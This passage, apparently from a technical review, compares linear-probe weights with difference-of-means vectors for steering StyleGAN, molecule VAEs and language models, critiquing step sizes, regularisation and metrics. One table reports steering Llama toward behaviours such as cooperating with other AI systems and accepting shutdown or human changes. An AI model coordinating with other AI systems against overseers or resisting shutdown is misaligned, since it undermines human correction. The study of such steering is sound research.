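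The correction failed in W, StyleGAN's second latent space, whose codes a small network computes from the Gaussian codes. The age direction in W was already almost perpendicular to the glasses direction, so the correction subtracted almost nothing, and moving along the age direction still added glasses. If the glasses probe's weights had been the gradient of the decoded attribute, a small step perpendicular to them could not have added glasses. The weights therefore probably missed part of what the generator uses to draw glasses. Stein's lemma does not apply here, because codes in W are not Gaussian.

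*POLYGANDR* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an editing tool for StyleGAN2 and Stable Diffusion XL that uses no classifier. Users pick two groups of examples, such as short and long hair, and steer along the difference between the groups' average codes. This straight line is treated as a fast approximation, because a direction that works near one code may not work near another, and the tool displays the path so that the user can correct it.

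### Molecules and the effect of distance

Du, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied the boundary method to molecule generators in *ChemSpacE*. In an earlier poster, Du and colleagues explained that the method assumes a boundary in latent space separates molecules with a property, such as drug-likeness, from those without it, and that the vector perpendicular to the boundary controls the property. They found the method about as good as earlier black-box search at finding molecules with better properties, and considerably faster.

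In *Navigating Chemical Space with Latent Flows*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared this kind of direction with several alternatives on a single VAE with 1,024-dimensional codes and a dataset of about 4.3 million molecules. They took ten steps from each of 1,000 random codes and decoded every point. A path was a strict success if the property never fell, the similarity to the starting molecule never rose, and the path contained at least three different molecules. A relaxed version allowed the property to fall by up to 5 percent of its range and similarity to rise by up to 0.1.

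Averaged over six properties, the support-vector direction had a strict success rate of 6.2 percent and a relaxed rate of 22.8 percent. Following the gradient of a neural-network predictor, recalculated at every step, raised these only to 7.6 and 28.8 percent. The strict rates are low partly because a single dip in ten steps makes a path fail. Under the relaxed rule, a path can pass even if the property hardly changes. For predicted activity against the dopamine receptor DRD2, one random direction had a relaxed success rate of 87 percent, compared with 18 percent for the trained direction. Under the strict rule, the random direction's rate was 0.5 percent and the trained direction's was 3.2 percent.

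Random directions also did well in a longer test. Wei and colleagues started from the 800 molecules in a standard dataset with the lowest penalised logP, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water, with deductions for large rings and difficult synthesis. They took 1,000 steps from each molecule and kept the best one they found. The trained direction improved the score by 12.1 on average and the random direction by 11.8. Starting from the worst molecules and keeping the best result makes improvement easy. The trained direction had a clear advantage only when the new molecule had to stay similar to the original. At the tightest similarity limit, the average improvement was 5.7 with the trained direction and 2.4 with the random one, although the search succeeded for only about a fifth of the molecules with either direction.

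Wei and colleagues traced part of the random direction's success to the length of the codes. Almost every property they examined was correlated with this length, which was usually close to 32, the square root of 1,024. If *u* is a random direction of length one, then

‖h + αu‖² ≈ ‖h‖² + α²

After 1,000 steps of size 0.1, the norm of a typical code has grown from 32 to about 105. Steering in any direction therefore changes the properties that depend on the norm and takes the code far outside the region where the decoder was trained. Walks of 1,000 steps along the support-vector direction often ended at the same few molecules.

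A linear probe cannot detect the effect of code length on a property if the codes are spread symmetrically around zero, because length is then uncorrelated with every coordinate. Traversing in both directions from the starting point can reveal the effect. Moving far enough either way makes the code longer, so an effect of length changes the property in the same way on both sides, whereas a good steering direction raises the property on one side and lowers it on the other.

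### Fifteen properties of a molecule generator

For each property, Elabid and colleagues fitted least squares to standardised latent codes, converted the weights back to the original coordinates and scaled the vector to length one. Each of the 50 paths ran 150 units in both directions from its starting code. The VAE's decoder generates each SELFIES string one symbol at a time, using the latent code and the previous symbols. They plotted the median and interquartile range of the decoded property across the paths.

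Six properties rose steadily: polar surface area, the number of heavy (non-hydrogen) atoms, the number of hydrogen-bond acceptors, the fraction of carbon atoms with only single bonds, the Bertz index of structural complexity, and cLogP, an estimate of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water. The table compares these with the other properties, giving R-squared for a linear probe, for a linear probe after confound control, and for a small neural network.

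| Property | Linear probe | Linear probe after confound control | Neural network | Decoded property along the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy atoms | 0.975 | 0.655 | 0.996 | rises steadily |
| Bertz complexity | 0.951 | 0.701 | 0.986 | rises steadily |
| Single-bonded carbon fraction | 0.895 | 0.831 | 0.982 | rises steadily |
| Polar surface area | 0.806 | 0.686 | 0.946 | rises steadily |
| Hydrogen-bond acceptors | 0.801 | 0.676 | 0.926 | rises steadily |
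| cLogP | 0.797 | 0.686 | 0.934 | rises steadily |
| Molecular weight | 0.948 | 0.592 | 0.990 | not among the clearest cases |
| Rings | 0.938 | 0.794 | 0.985 | less regular |
| Aromatic rings | 0.894 | 0.756 | 0.955 | less regular |
| Synthetic accessibility | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.814 | unstable |
| Rotatable bonds | 0.691 | 0.475 | 0.909 | no traversal reported |
| Hydrogen-bond donors | 0.500 | 0.462 | 0.792 | no traversal reported |
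| Drug-likeness (QED) | 0.462 | 0.391 | 0.803 | no traversal reported |
| Bridgehead atoms | 0.152 | 0.121 | 0.785 | no traversal reported |
| Spiro atoms | 0.088 | 0.073 | 0.628 | no traversal reported |

How easily a property can be read only partly predicts whether its traversal works. The number of rings is easier to read than cLogP, yet it rose less steadily. Elabid and colleagues attribute this to ring counts being whole numbers, but counts of heavy atoms and hydrogen-bond acceptors are also whole numbers, and they rose steadily. A more likely reason is that closing a ring requires several symbols in the string to fit together, whereas a single symbol can add an atom.

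Judged by the synthetic accessibility score, molecules far from the start were harder to make than those near it, which is consistent with an effect of distance. In Wei and colleagues' model, this score was also among the properties most strongly tied to the distance travelled along a random direction. Distance alone cannot explain the six steady properties, because they rose from one end of the line to the other.

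These traversals moved codes by as much as 150 units, more than nine times the typical length of a code drawn from the 256-dimensional prior, which is about 16. If the encoded molecules have a similar spread, the far ends of all 50 paths point within about 6 degrees of the steering direction or its opposite, and the starting molecule contributes little. The actual spread may be wider, because the training penalty that pulls codes towards the prior was weak. Even so, the middle of each path is a better test than the ends of whether one direction suits many molecules. Every SELFIES string decodes to a valid molecule, so valid output does not show that a code is still in a familiar region.

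A rising median also doesn't show that each path rises steadily. If each of the 50 paths dipped once, at a different place, all of them would fail Wei and colleagues' strict test, but the median could still rise throughout.

### Controlling for the length of the string

To check how far the probes relied on features of the SELFIES string, Elabid and colleagues counted its symbols, branch symbols and ring symbols, and measured the entropy of its symbols, which reflects how varied they are. They fitted a ridge regression to predict each property from these four numbers alone, then subtracted its predictions from the actual values. They fitted a new linear probe from the latent codes to these residuals. The R-squared after confound control is the share of the residuals' variance that this probe explains.

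For the single-bonded carbon fraction, R-squared fell only from 0.895 to 0.831. For the number of heavy atoms it fell from 0.975 to 0.655, and for molecular weight from 0.948 to 0.592. The number of heavy atoms has a rank correlation of 0.98 with string length, because each extra atom usually needs an extra symbol, so subtracting what length predicts removes most of the property. A large fall therefore does not necessarily mean that the original probe used a shortcut. The traversal is more informative here, since RDKit counted the atoms in the decoded molecules and the count rose.

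The control matters more for polar surface area. The four string features explain 38 percent of its variance, and a larger molecule has more room for polar atoms, so the traversal may have raised polar surface area partly by making molecules bigger. The single-bonded carbon fraction is a ratio, so making a molecule bigger doesn't raise it by itself. Its steady rise is therefore better evidence of a specific chemical change.

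Elabid and colleagues used the residuals only to decide which properties were worth traversing, and steered with weights fitted to the original properties, so the control does not remove string length from the steering vector. They found that the original directions were much more aligned with the directions for string features than random directions were. Directions fitted to the residuals were less aligned with the string-feature directions than the original ones, but still more aligned than random ones. Steering the main model with the residual probe's weights while tracking the number of heavy atoms would show how much of each effect comes from size.

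### What a neural network could read

The neural network, which had two hidden layers, predicted every property better than the linear probe did. Its R-squared was higher by an average of 0.09 for the six properties that rose steadily and 0.40 for the last five in the table. The gap was greatest for bridgehead atoms, where bridged ring systems join, and spiro atoms, each of which is the only atom that two neighbouring rings share. For spiro atoms, R-squared was 0.09 with the linear probe and 0.63 with the network.

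The latent code clearly contains this information, but a single weighted sum cannot extract it. Rare structures are one example. If most molecules have no spiro atoms, a good predictor has to stay near zero over most of the latent space and rise in a few regions. A linear formula cannot do that, because it changes at the same rate everywhere.

Elabid and colleagues conclude that such properties have no stable global direction and suggest following the network's gradient, which differs for each molecule. Their traversals did not cover the last five properties in the table, so the prediction that straight-line steering would fail for them is untested. It is also uncertain how much the gradient would help, because in Wei and colleagues' ten-step test, recalculating it at every step worked only slightly better than using a fixed direction.

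### Readable properties in two weaker models

Elabid and colleagues also trained two VAEs whose decoders predict all the symbols of a molecule's string at once. One used standard attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different positions, and the other used linear attention, an approximation that takes less computation. The linear-attention model reproduced 99.8 percent of strings exactly, compared with 97.8 percent for the main model and 96.1 percent for the standard-attention model.

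Linear probes could also read many properties from these models. In the linear-attention model, R-squared was 0.67 for cLogP, 0.78 for the single-bonded carbon fraction and 0.71 for hydrogen-bond acceptors. Steering along a probe's direction left the decoded molecule practically unchanged over long stretches near the starting code. When the property changed, it often jumped or reversed, and the probe's direction was not clearly better than random directions or the directions for string features.

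The standard-attention model responded more strongly, but not steadily. The single-bonded carbon fraction rose quickly, then levelled off. The number of hydrogen-bond acceptors rose and later fell, even though its R-squared of 0.76 was only slightly below the 0.80 that accompanied steady steering in the main model. cLogP rose and fell in a pattern that depended on step length.

The decoders may cause some of this. When Elabid and colleagues decoded 5,000 random codes, 99.6 percent of the valid molecules from the main model were distinct, compared with 81 percent for the linear-attention model and 77 percent for the standard-attention model. A decoder that maps many codes to the same molecule will produce plateaus along almost any line. The probes' R-squared does not measure this, because the probes are fitted to encoded molecules without using the decoder's output for other codes. The decoder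 and the latent space both differ between the models, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

### The ridge ablation

Elabid and colleagues repeated the linear probes with a ridge penalty. The table covers 14 properties and gives R-squared for ridge regression in the main model and the gain over least squares, with and without confound control.

| Property | Ridge | Gain | Ridge after confound control | Gain |
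|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy atoms | 0.988 | 0.013 | 0.769 | 0.114 |
| Molecular weight | 0.966 | 0.018 | 0.700 | 0.108 |
| Bertz complexity | 0.968 | 0.017 | 0.754 | 0.053 |
| Rings | 0.957 | 0.019 | 0.851 | 0.056 |
| Aromatic rings | 0.909 | 0.015 | 0.777 | 0.021 |
| cLogP | 0.844 | 0.048 | 0.755 | 0.069 |
| Polar surface area | 0.867 | 0.061 | 0.773 | 0.087 |
| Hydrogen-bond acceptors | 0.839 | 0.038 | 0.714 | 0.038 |
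| Single-bonded carbon fraction | 0.915 | 0.020 | 0.854 | 0.023 |
| Hydrogen-bond donors | 0.554 | 0.054 | 0.521 | 0.059 |
| Rotatable bonds | 0.764 | 0.073 | 0.596 | 0.121 |
| Spiro atoms | 0.107 | 0.020 | 0.091 | 0.019 |
| Bridgehead atoms | 0.188 | 0.036 | 0.156 | 0.035 |
| Drug-likeness (QED) | 0.512 | 0.050 | 0.442 | 0.052 |
| Mean | 0.741 | 0.034 | 0.625 | 0.061 |

Ridge regression predicted every property better. Elabid and colleagues avoided it for steering because the penalty might rotate the vector, but in the ablation they did not report the angle between the two vectors or a traversal along the ridge vector.

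The settings in the paper's appendix suggest that the penalty hardly rotated the probes' weight vectors. The probes used standardised codes, whose coordinates have variance one. For the main model, at least some of the ridge probes had a fixed penalty of 0.01. Under the usual software convention, the penalty per example is 0.01 divided by the 635,522 training molecules, or about 0.000000016. A penalty this small shrinks a component of the weight vector by 1 percent or more only if the codes' variance along the corresponding eigenvector of their covariance matrix is below about 0.0000016.

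The largest penalty in the search described in the appendix is 1,000, or about 0.0016 per example. Even at that penalty, if the smallest variance along any eigenvector were a hundredth of the average, the eigenvalue formula would limit the rotation to about 4 degrees. If the probes used all the training molecules, the two vectors in the ablation should therefore be almost identical, and so should their R-squared scores.

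The standard-attention model, which has the same number of latent coordinates and the same training molecules, fits this prediction. Ridge regression raised its R-squared by only 0.001, averaged over the 13 properties with both scores in all three models. The average gain was 0.031 in the main model and 0.061 in the linear-attention model, more than such a small penalty should produce.

A much smaller training set would not explain the pattern of gains either. Sampling noise could account for the gain in polar surface area only if the least-squares probe had been trained on about 800 molecules. The unexplained variance under least squares was 2.2 times that under ridge regression for heavy atoms but only 1.02 times for spiro atoms, whereas sampling noise would have increased it by roughly the same factor for every property. A penalty that suppresses noise also normally helps most when the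 signal is weak, but here the property with the weakest signal gained almost nothing.

The stability test also suggests this. Elabid and colleagues refitted each probe 100 times on random resamples of the training data, and the median cosine with the original direction was close to 1 for nearly every property. If the probes had been fitted on 800 molecules, the directions for weakly readable properties such as drug-likeness would have varied much more. The appendix describes separate sets of notebooks with different ridge settings, so the fits behind the two columns may have differed in more than the penalty.

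Even a stronger penalty might not have rotated the vectors much if the latent codes vary about equally in all directions. The cosine between two probes would then match the correlation between their scores, as it roughly did in the face generators. The two are also close in the main molecule model, where heavy atoms and molecular weight have a correlation of 0.95 and a probe cosine of 0.94. The figures are 0.80 and 0.82 for polar surface area and hydrogen-bond acceptors, and −0.67 and −0.68 for aromatic rings and the single-bonded carbon fraction.

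The clearest exception is the pair of spiro and bridgehead atoms, with a correlation of 0.03 and a cosine of 0.60. This is not evidence against equal variances, because the linear probes explain too little of either property for their scores to be a good guide to how the properties are correlated.

The successful traversals therefore show that least-squares weights can steer this generator, but they give no reason to prefer those weights to ridge weights. Elabid and colleagues would have needed a ridge penalty of about 635,000, more than 600 times the largest they tried, to make the penalty per example comparable to the average variance. Measuring the angle between the least-squares and ridge vectors at that setting would take little computation. If the angle were small, a useful comparison of the two vectors would need a generator whose latent codes vary much more in some directions than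 in others.

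## Language-model comparisons of probe weights with the difference of means

Several groups have computed a probe's weight vector and the difference of means from the same examples and steered a language model with each. The difference of means has usually worked better, but how much better depends heavily on how the researchers set the steering strength.

### Early work on truthfulness

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, trace steering with the difference of means to Larsen and colleagues (2016), who used it to change visual attributes in generated images.

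Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, compared steering along the difference of means with steering along probe weights. They fitted a linear probe to the output of each attention head in LLaMA-7B, kept the heads whose probes predicted truthfulness best, and added a vector to the output of those heads while the model answered questions that invite common misconceptions. The difference of means made the answers more truthful than the probe weights did. They measured steering strength in standard deviations of the head's output along the chosen direction, so the same setting gives a longer step along a direction in which the output varies more.

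Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used logistic regression and the difference of means to compute truth directions from simple true and false statements. They added each direction to the hidden states of LLaMA-2 models while the models classified statements as true or false. The two directions were about equally accurate at classifying new kinds of statement, but adding the difference of means changed the models' answers more.

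### AxBench

Wu and colleagues ran a much broader comparison on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, at layers 10 and 20, and Gemma-2-9B, at layers 20 and 31. At each layer they tested 500 concepts, such as references to rental services or elements of C++ syntax. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of which expressed it. GPT-4o-mini generated the positive examples and the Gemma model generated the negative ones, so both vectors can pick up the difference in style between GPT-4o-mini and Gemma as well as the concept.

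The probe was a logistic regression on the hidden states of individual tokens, and the difference of means used the same tokens. Wu and colleagues scaled both vectors to length one.

To measure detection, they calculated AUROC on about 72 new texts per concept, some of which used a related word in a different sense. To measure steering, they added the vector while the model answered ten general instructions per concept. GPT-4o-mini then gave each answer three separate scores of 0, 1 or 2, for expressing the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero.

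The table also includes prompting and a vector called ReFT-r1. When prompting is used for steering, a language model writes a request to include the concept, and this request goes before the instruction. When prompting is used for detection, a language model rates how strongly the text expresses the concept. ReFT-r1 is trained for both tasks at once, so that its dot product with the hidden state detects the concept and adding it to the hidden state makes the model more likely to write the positive examples.

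| Method | Detection, average AUROC | Steering, 2B layer 10 | Steering, 2B layer 20 | Steering, 9B layer 20 | Steering, 9B layer 31 | Steering, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |

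The probe and the difference of means detected concepts equally well on average, but the difference of means steered more than twice as well. At layer 31 of the larger model, the probe detected concepts better (AUROC 0.942 against 0.921) but still steered worse.

All of the vectors did poorly in absolute terms. An answer scores between 1 and 2 overall if it gets at least one point on each of the three scales, and zero otherwise. An average of 0.098 therefore means that only 5 to 10 percent of the answers steered with the probe expressed the concept and were relevant and fluent, compared with 12 to 24 percent for the difference of means and 45 to 89 percent for prompting. The difference of means also falls well short of what a single added vector can do, since ReFT-r1 adds one and scored much higher.

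### Why similar detection went with different steering

The detection test was fairly easy. A logistic regression on word counts, with no access to the hidden states, reached an AUROC of 0.914. Many different directions could probably score about 0.94, so a good score is weak evidence of which direction changes the output.

Another of Wu and colleagues' results supports this. They steered with features from a sparse autoencoder, comparing features chosen by their automatically written descriptions with features chosen by their AUROC on the training examples. Choosing by AUROC raised the average detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157.

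The gap may exist because the probe's weight vector is a filter and the difference of means is a pattern, so steering with the probe also changes coordinates unrelated to the concept.

The step size may also have contributed. Wu and colleagues multiplied each vector by a factor and by the largest dot product between that vector and any hidden state in the detection data. This dot product tends to be larger in directions where the hidden states vary more. In the earlier two-channel example, where the discriminant was 63 degrees from the difference of means, a score two standard deviations above the mean of the positive class is 3.5 along the difference of means and 1.2 along the discriminant. The same factor would therefore give a step almost three times as long along the difference of means as along the discriminant.

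Wu and colleagues tried 14 factors between 0.2 and 5. For each concept, they chose the best factor on five of the instructions and reported the score on the other five. Choosing the factor this way can offset some of the difference in step length. But the dot products are not centred, so the step also depends on how far the average hidden state lies along the vector, which is unrelated to the concept.

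The result for a vector trained only for steering suggests that step size matters. Wu and colleagues optimised this vector to make the model write the positive examples, yet it had the lowest steering score of all, 0.026. They used the same rule as for the other vectors but didn't scale this one to length one, so doubling its length would make the step four times as long. The score is more likely to be this low because the strength was poorly chosen than because the direction was poor.

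The probe's regularisation is also unusual because Wu and colleagues combined weight decay with rescaling the weight vector to length one during training. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at each training step and normally acts much like a ridge penalty. They tuned it by detection score on ten concepts. If they rescaled the vector after every step, the rescaling undid the shrinkage, and the weight decay changed the relative size of each update by no more than 0.05 percent.

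Fixing the weight vector's length at one is a form of regularisation. If the best unpenalised vector is longer than one, this gives the same direction as some ridge penalty. The strength of that penalty depends on the scale of the hidden states, and nobody chose it for prediction or steering. Wu and colleagues didn't test how much of the gap came from the directions, the step sizes or the regularisation.

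### Six behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller gap in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, where they compared the difference of means with a logistic probe that had an explicit ridge penalty. They used 290 to 1,000 multiple-choice questions for each of six behaviours. Each question appeared once with an answer that showed the behaviour and once with an answer that did not. They computed both vectors from the last token's hidden state at layer 25.

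They then steered the model on 50 open-ended questions per behaviour, and GPT-4o mini judged the answers. The success rate is the number of answers that showed the behaviour with steering, minus the number that did so without it, divided by 50. They treated the steering strength as an adjustable setting but did not report its value or the value of λ.

| Behaviour the steering aims for | Probe | Difference of means |
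|---|---|---|
| Cooperating with other AI systems | 24% | 38% |
| Refusing requests | 32% | 34% |
| Agreeing with the user | 16% | 16% |
| Accepting being shut down | 10% | 14% |
| Preferring a small immediate reward | 8% | 2% |
| Accepting changes by humans | 14% | 14% |

Across all 300 questions, the difference of means produced a net gain of 59 answers and the probe 52. The two vectors differed by more than three questions only for cooperation between AI systems. Zhao and colleagues also tested three of the behaviours at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. The difference of means did better on all three, with 14 percent against 8, 10 against 6, and 8 against 6, but each gap was three questions or fewer.

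The paired design may have helped both vectors. Because each question appears with both answers, its topic cancels exactly in the difference of means and doesn't help a probe predict the label. The ridge penalty may also have brought the probe's weight vector closer to the difference of means, but this is hard to tell without the value of λ or the angle between the vectors.

Zhao and colleagues suspected that irrelevant features in the hidden states were weakening both vectors. They passed each hidden state through a sparse autoencoder, kept only the features whose average activity differed most between the two classes, and recomputed the vectors. They tested this with 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 features and reported that filtering generally improved both methods.

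For the probe, this conclusion depends on using the test results to pick the best number of features separately for each behaviour. When the same number of features was used for all six behaviours, filtering lowered the probe's average success rate from 17 percent to between 12 and 16 percent, whatever that number was. The difference of means went from an average of 20 percent to between 19 and 23 percent, with a rise in three of the four settings. Filtering seems to have helped the difference of means a little and made the probe worse.

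### A directly optimised vector as a control

If steering fails with both the probe's weight vector and the difference of means, both vectors may have the wrong direction, or no fixed vector may work. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, tried to distinguish these cases by adding a third vector, which they optimised directly to make the correct answer more likely.

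A small language model with four layers and 3 million parameters was trained on an arithmetic puzzle. It must combine some of six given numbers to reach a target. It writes out each step, returns to an earlier state when it abandons an attempt, and ends with a formula for the target. It solved 71 percent of the test puzzles. A linear probe predicted whether the final formula would be correct, with an AUROC that rose to about 0.94 by the end of the written steps.

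Nwadike and colleagues trained the third vector by gradient descent to raise the probability of a correct formula, keeping the model frozen. They scaled all three kinds of vector to length one and chose the steering strengths on validation puzzles. They then ran the model on each test puzzle with and without steering and counted the answers that changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

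None of the vectors helped reliably. Steering attention heads corrected at most 5 answers out of 256. The difference of means corrected 5 and spoiled 4, and the optimised vector corrected 5 and spoiled 3. The probe, applied to all 22 available heads, corrected 3 and spoiled 7. Even the probe's result could easily be chance, since a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time if steering were equally likely to help or harm.

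Nwadike and colleagues also steered other parts of the model and varied the position, sign and number of interventions. More interventions changed more answers, mostly for the worse. The vectors changed the length of the model's solutions and its use of backtracking, but did not improve its reasoning.

Nwadike and colleagues' choice of steering strength was a weak point, because the comparison they report tested each strength on only 16 validation puzzles. If steering changes about 3 percent of answers, as in the examples above, a sample of 16 will often show no change.

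The optimised vector is also a limited control. Nwadike and colleagues trained it to make the model produce the correct formula after steps the model had already written without steering. If those steps had not reached a solution, the vector would have had to supply a different formula for each puzzle, which a fixed vector cannot do. The probe and the difference of means have the same problem, since the right next move depends on the numbers in the puzzle. At best, a fixed vector could make the model search more carefully. The failure of all three is therefore weak evidence about steering properties such as sentiment, where a similar shift may suit many texts.

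### Accuracy and stability of a tuned ridge probe

Gao and colleagues made a larger comparison of the two vectors as detectors when they introduced RAPTOR, their ridge-penalised logistic probe for steering. They tested six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen 2.5, Gemma and Llama 3.1 families, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. The six datasets cover sentiment, statements about cities, general claims, factual associations, hate speech and sarcastic headlines. The researchers fitted a separate probe at every layer, using the last token of each text.

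For each probe, they tried 100 values of λ, the largest a million times the smallest, and kept the one with the highest validation accuracy. They started with the strongest penalty and switched to a weaker one only if accuracy improved, so ties went to the stronger penalty. For comparison, they fitted a logistic probe with a weak fixed penalty.

| Method | Accuracy, average over layers | Accuracy, best layer | Stability |
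|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned ridge probe | 81.85% | 86.64% | 0.90 |
| Probe with a fixed penalty | 78.33% | 83.56% | 0.81 |
| Difference of means | 74.70% | 82.68% | 0.99 |

The tuned probe was 7.15 percentage points more accurate than the difference of means when averaged over layers, and 3.96 points more accurate at the best layer. Some of this gap may come from the classification threshold rather than the direction. Gao and colleagues set the threshold for the difference of means halfway between the two class means and did not tune it. This threshold can be poor if one class is more spread out than the other. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it would have compared the two directions more cleanly.

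Tuning λ improved prediction in this comparison. On the general claims, best-layer accuracy averaged over the six models was 67.1 percent with the fixed penalty, 69.9 percent with the difference of means and 73.4 percent with the tuned penalty. A direction between a weakly penalised probe and the difference of means can evidently predict better than either, although with Gao and colleagues' standardisation, the probe's direction does not converge exactly to the difference of means as λ increases.

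Stability is the average cosine similarity between 20 refits, each leaving out a random fifth of the training data. The table gives the median across 18 combinations of model and dataset, after averaging over layers within each combination. The difference of means was more stable because it averages over examples and does not try to correct for correlations between coordinates. Each refit of the tuned probe also used a newly selected λ, which may have rotated its vector further.

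### A success rate that algebra guarantees

Gao and colleagues steered with the tuned probe on four of the datasets, both towards and away from each property. They report a success rate of 1.000 in all eight tests. They counted a success when the probe itself gave the edited hidden state a probability of at least 0.9999 for the property, or at most 0.0001 when steering away from it.

The formula for the step size makes this result certain. For a logistic probe, a probability of 0.9999 corresponds to a score g = w·h + b of about 9.21. If the hidden state's score is lower than that, Gao and colleagues add the unit vector w/‖w‖ with strength

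α = (9.21 − g) / ‖w‖

This adds α‖w‖ = 9.21 − g to the score, so every edit reaches the target exactly. Hidden states already past the target count as successes without an edit. A probe trained on shuffled labels would also have a success rate of 1.000, unless its weights were all zero or an accuracy filter excluded it.

This rate is a poor guide to the content of the text, as one of Gao and colleagues' own examples shows. They steered a neutral sentence about social media towards hate speech. The probe's reading reached its target, but the model wrote "Understanding diverse perspectives fosters a richer and more inclusive society", which is close to the opposite of hate speech.

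With this rule, the ridge penalty also affects the size of the steering step, because the strength depends on the vector's length. Suppose a hidden state has a score of 1 and the edit has to add 8.21 to it. If a stronger penalty halves both *w* and *b*, the score falls to 0.5 and the edit has to add 8.71 with a vector half as long. The step is then more than twice as long, even though the direction has not changed. The median strength in the eight tests ranged from 3.6 to 12.4, but the largest strength was 249.

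The probe's reading does not guarantee good text, so Gao and colleagues ran a separate test comparing the tuned probe with Gaussian Concept Subspace (GCS), which represents a concept as a distribution over probe directions. They set the strength for both methods by the same rule and generated continuations of 100 neutral film-review prompts, three times each. A language model then scored the continuations without information about which method had produced them.

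On a scale from 1 to 10, the strength of the intended sentiment was 1.74 without steering, 2.14 with GCS and 2.88 with the tuned probe. Scores for quality and naturalness were about 7.9 for both methods. The tuned probe therefore changed the text, but not by much. These averages cover only the 160 of 300 cases with valid outputs under every condition, so they may leave out the cases that steering damaged most.

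Gao and colleagues did not include the difference of means in this test, so none of their results shows whether the more accurate probe or the more stable difference of means is better for steering.

### The directions between the two vectors

Adding the difference of means to the judged test would have required another decision about step size, which can determine which vector performs better. In the example where the discriminant and the difference of means are 63 degrees apart, if both steps have the same length, the step along the difference of means moves the hidden state 2.2 times as far along the line between the class means but raises the probe's score only 0.45 times as much. If both steps must produce the same probe score, the step along the difference of means must be 2.2 times as long, and it moves the hidden state five times as far along that line. A fair comparison needs a limit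 on something outside the probe, such as the damage to unrelated outputs.

Even with such a limit, testing two fixed vectors would not show which direction between them steers best. If an intermediate direction were best, the probe and the difference of means could have similar scores, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the direction hardly matters. If the difference of means scored higher, as it did in AxBench, a slightly different direction might still do better.

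The probes in these studies also lie at different points on the ridge path. Wu and colleagues fixed the length of the weight vector, Zhao and colleagues used a penalty of unreported strength, and Gao and colleagues chose the penalty by validation accuracy. To find the best direction, a researcher would have to steer with weight vectors from probes trained at a series of penalties while holding the side effect constant, as Sadeghi and Becker did.

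## A sweep from the probe to the difference of means at a fixed side effect

Sadeghi and Becker steered three language models with a series of directions from a lightly penalised probe to the difference of means, δ. They measured how well each direction detects a property, and how much it changes the output when the side effect on unrelated text is the same for every direction. In all six combinations of model and property, the best penalty for steering was stronger than the best penalty for detection.

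### Fourteen directions in three models

The models are the instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions with lists of true and false answers. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them positive. They computed the directions from about half of the questions or reviews and tested them on the rest.

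The sweep uses 14 directions on the ridge path for class labels, (S + λI)⁻¹δ. Thirteen use values of *λ* from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, each about three times the one before, where *τ* is the average within-class variance per coordinate. The fourteenth is the difference of means. All 14 come from the same examples and formula, so they differ only in how strongly they correct for the spread within the classes.

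Sadeghi and Becker use AUROC to measure how well a direction classifies held-out texts. For steering towards truthfulness, they calculate the log-probability of the true answer minus that of the most likely false answer. The steering effect is the increase in this margin, and an increase of 0.69 doubles the ratio of the two probabilities. For sentiment, the steering effect is the change in the model's preference for positive over negative words.

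### Equal disturbance of neutral text

To set the step lengths, Sadeghi and Becker measure the side effect of each edit on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. The side effect *K* is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities without and with the edit. They then compare all directions at the same *K*.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, explain why this is fairer than using steps of equal length. For a small step of strength *α* along a direction *v*,

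K ≈ ½α² (v·Fv)

where *F* is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how quickly the next-token probabilities change as the hidden state moves. At a fixed *K*, the change in a measured score *g* is then approximately

√(2K) × (∇g·v) / √(v·Fv)

Suppose a steering vector of length 1 raises the score by 2 with a side effect of 0.004 in direction A, and by 1 with a side effect of 0.0005 in direction B. At equal length, A raises the score twice as much. But if the side effect grows with the square of the length, limiting it to 0.001 allows a length of only 0.5 in direction A, which raises the score by 1, and a length of 1.41 in direction B, which raises it by 1.41.

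The best direction under this rule is F⁻¹∇g. It may not lie on the ridge path between the probe and the difference of means, so a sweep along that path can miss it.

Sadeghi and Becker set the budget for each model and property to the side effect of the difference of means at a strength of 10 percent of the hidden state's norm. For Gemma, whose hidden states have much larger norms, they used 1 percent. The budgets ranged from 0.0013 to 0.0028 nats. For comparison, the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 53 percent of the time is about 0.002 nats. They steered with each direction at six strengths and interpolated to find its effect at the budget.

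The choice of budget made little difference to the main result. At budgets from a quarter to four times the original, the best steering direction still had a *λ* of at least 3τ in all six combinations. But *K* is measured only on the next token after neutral sentences, so two directions with the same *K* may disturb the task itself by different amounts.

### Where reading and steering peak

The table gives the best AUROC and the values of *λ* at which reading and steering were within one standard error of their best.

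| Property | Model | Best AUROC | λ for best reading | λ for best steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.960 | τ to 3τ | 316τ |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.961 | τ | 100τ to 316τ |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.968 | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.981 | 3τ | 32τ |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.966 | 3τ | 32τ |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.978 | τ | 10τ to 32τ |

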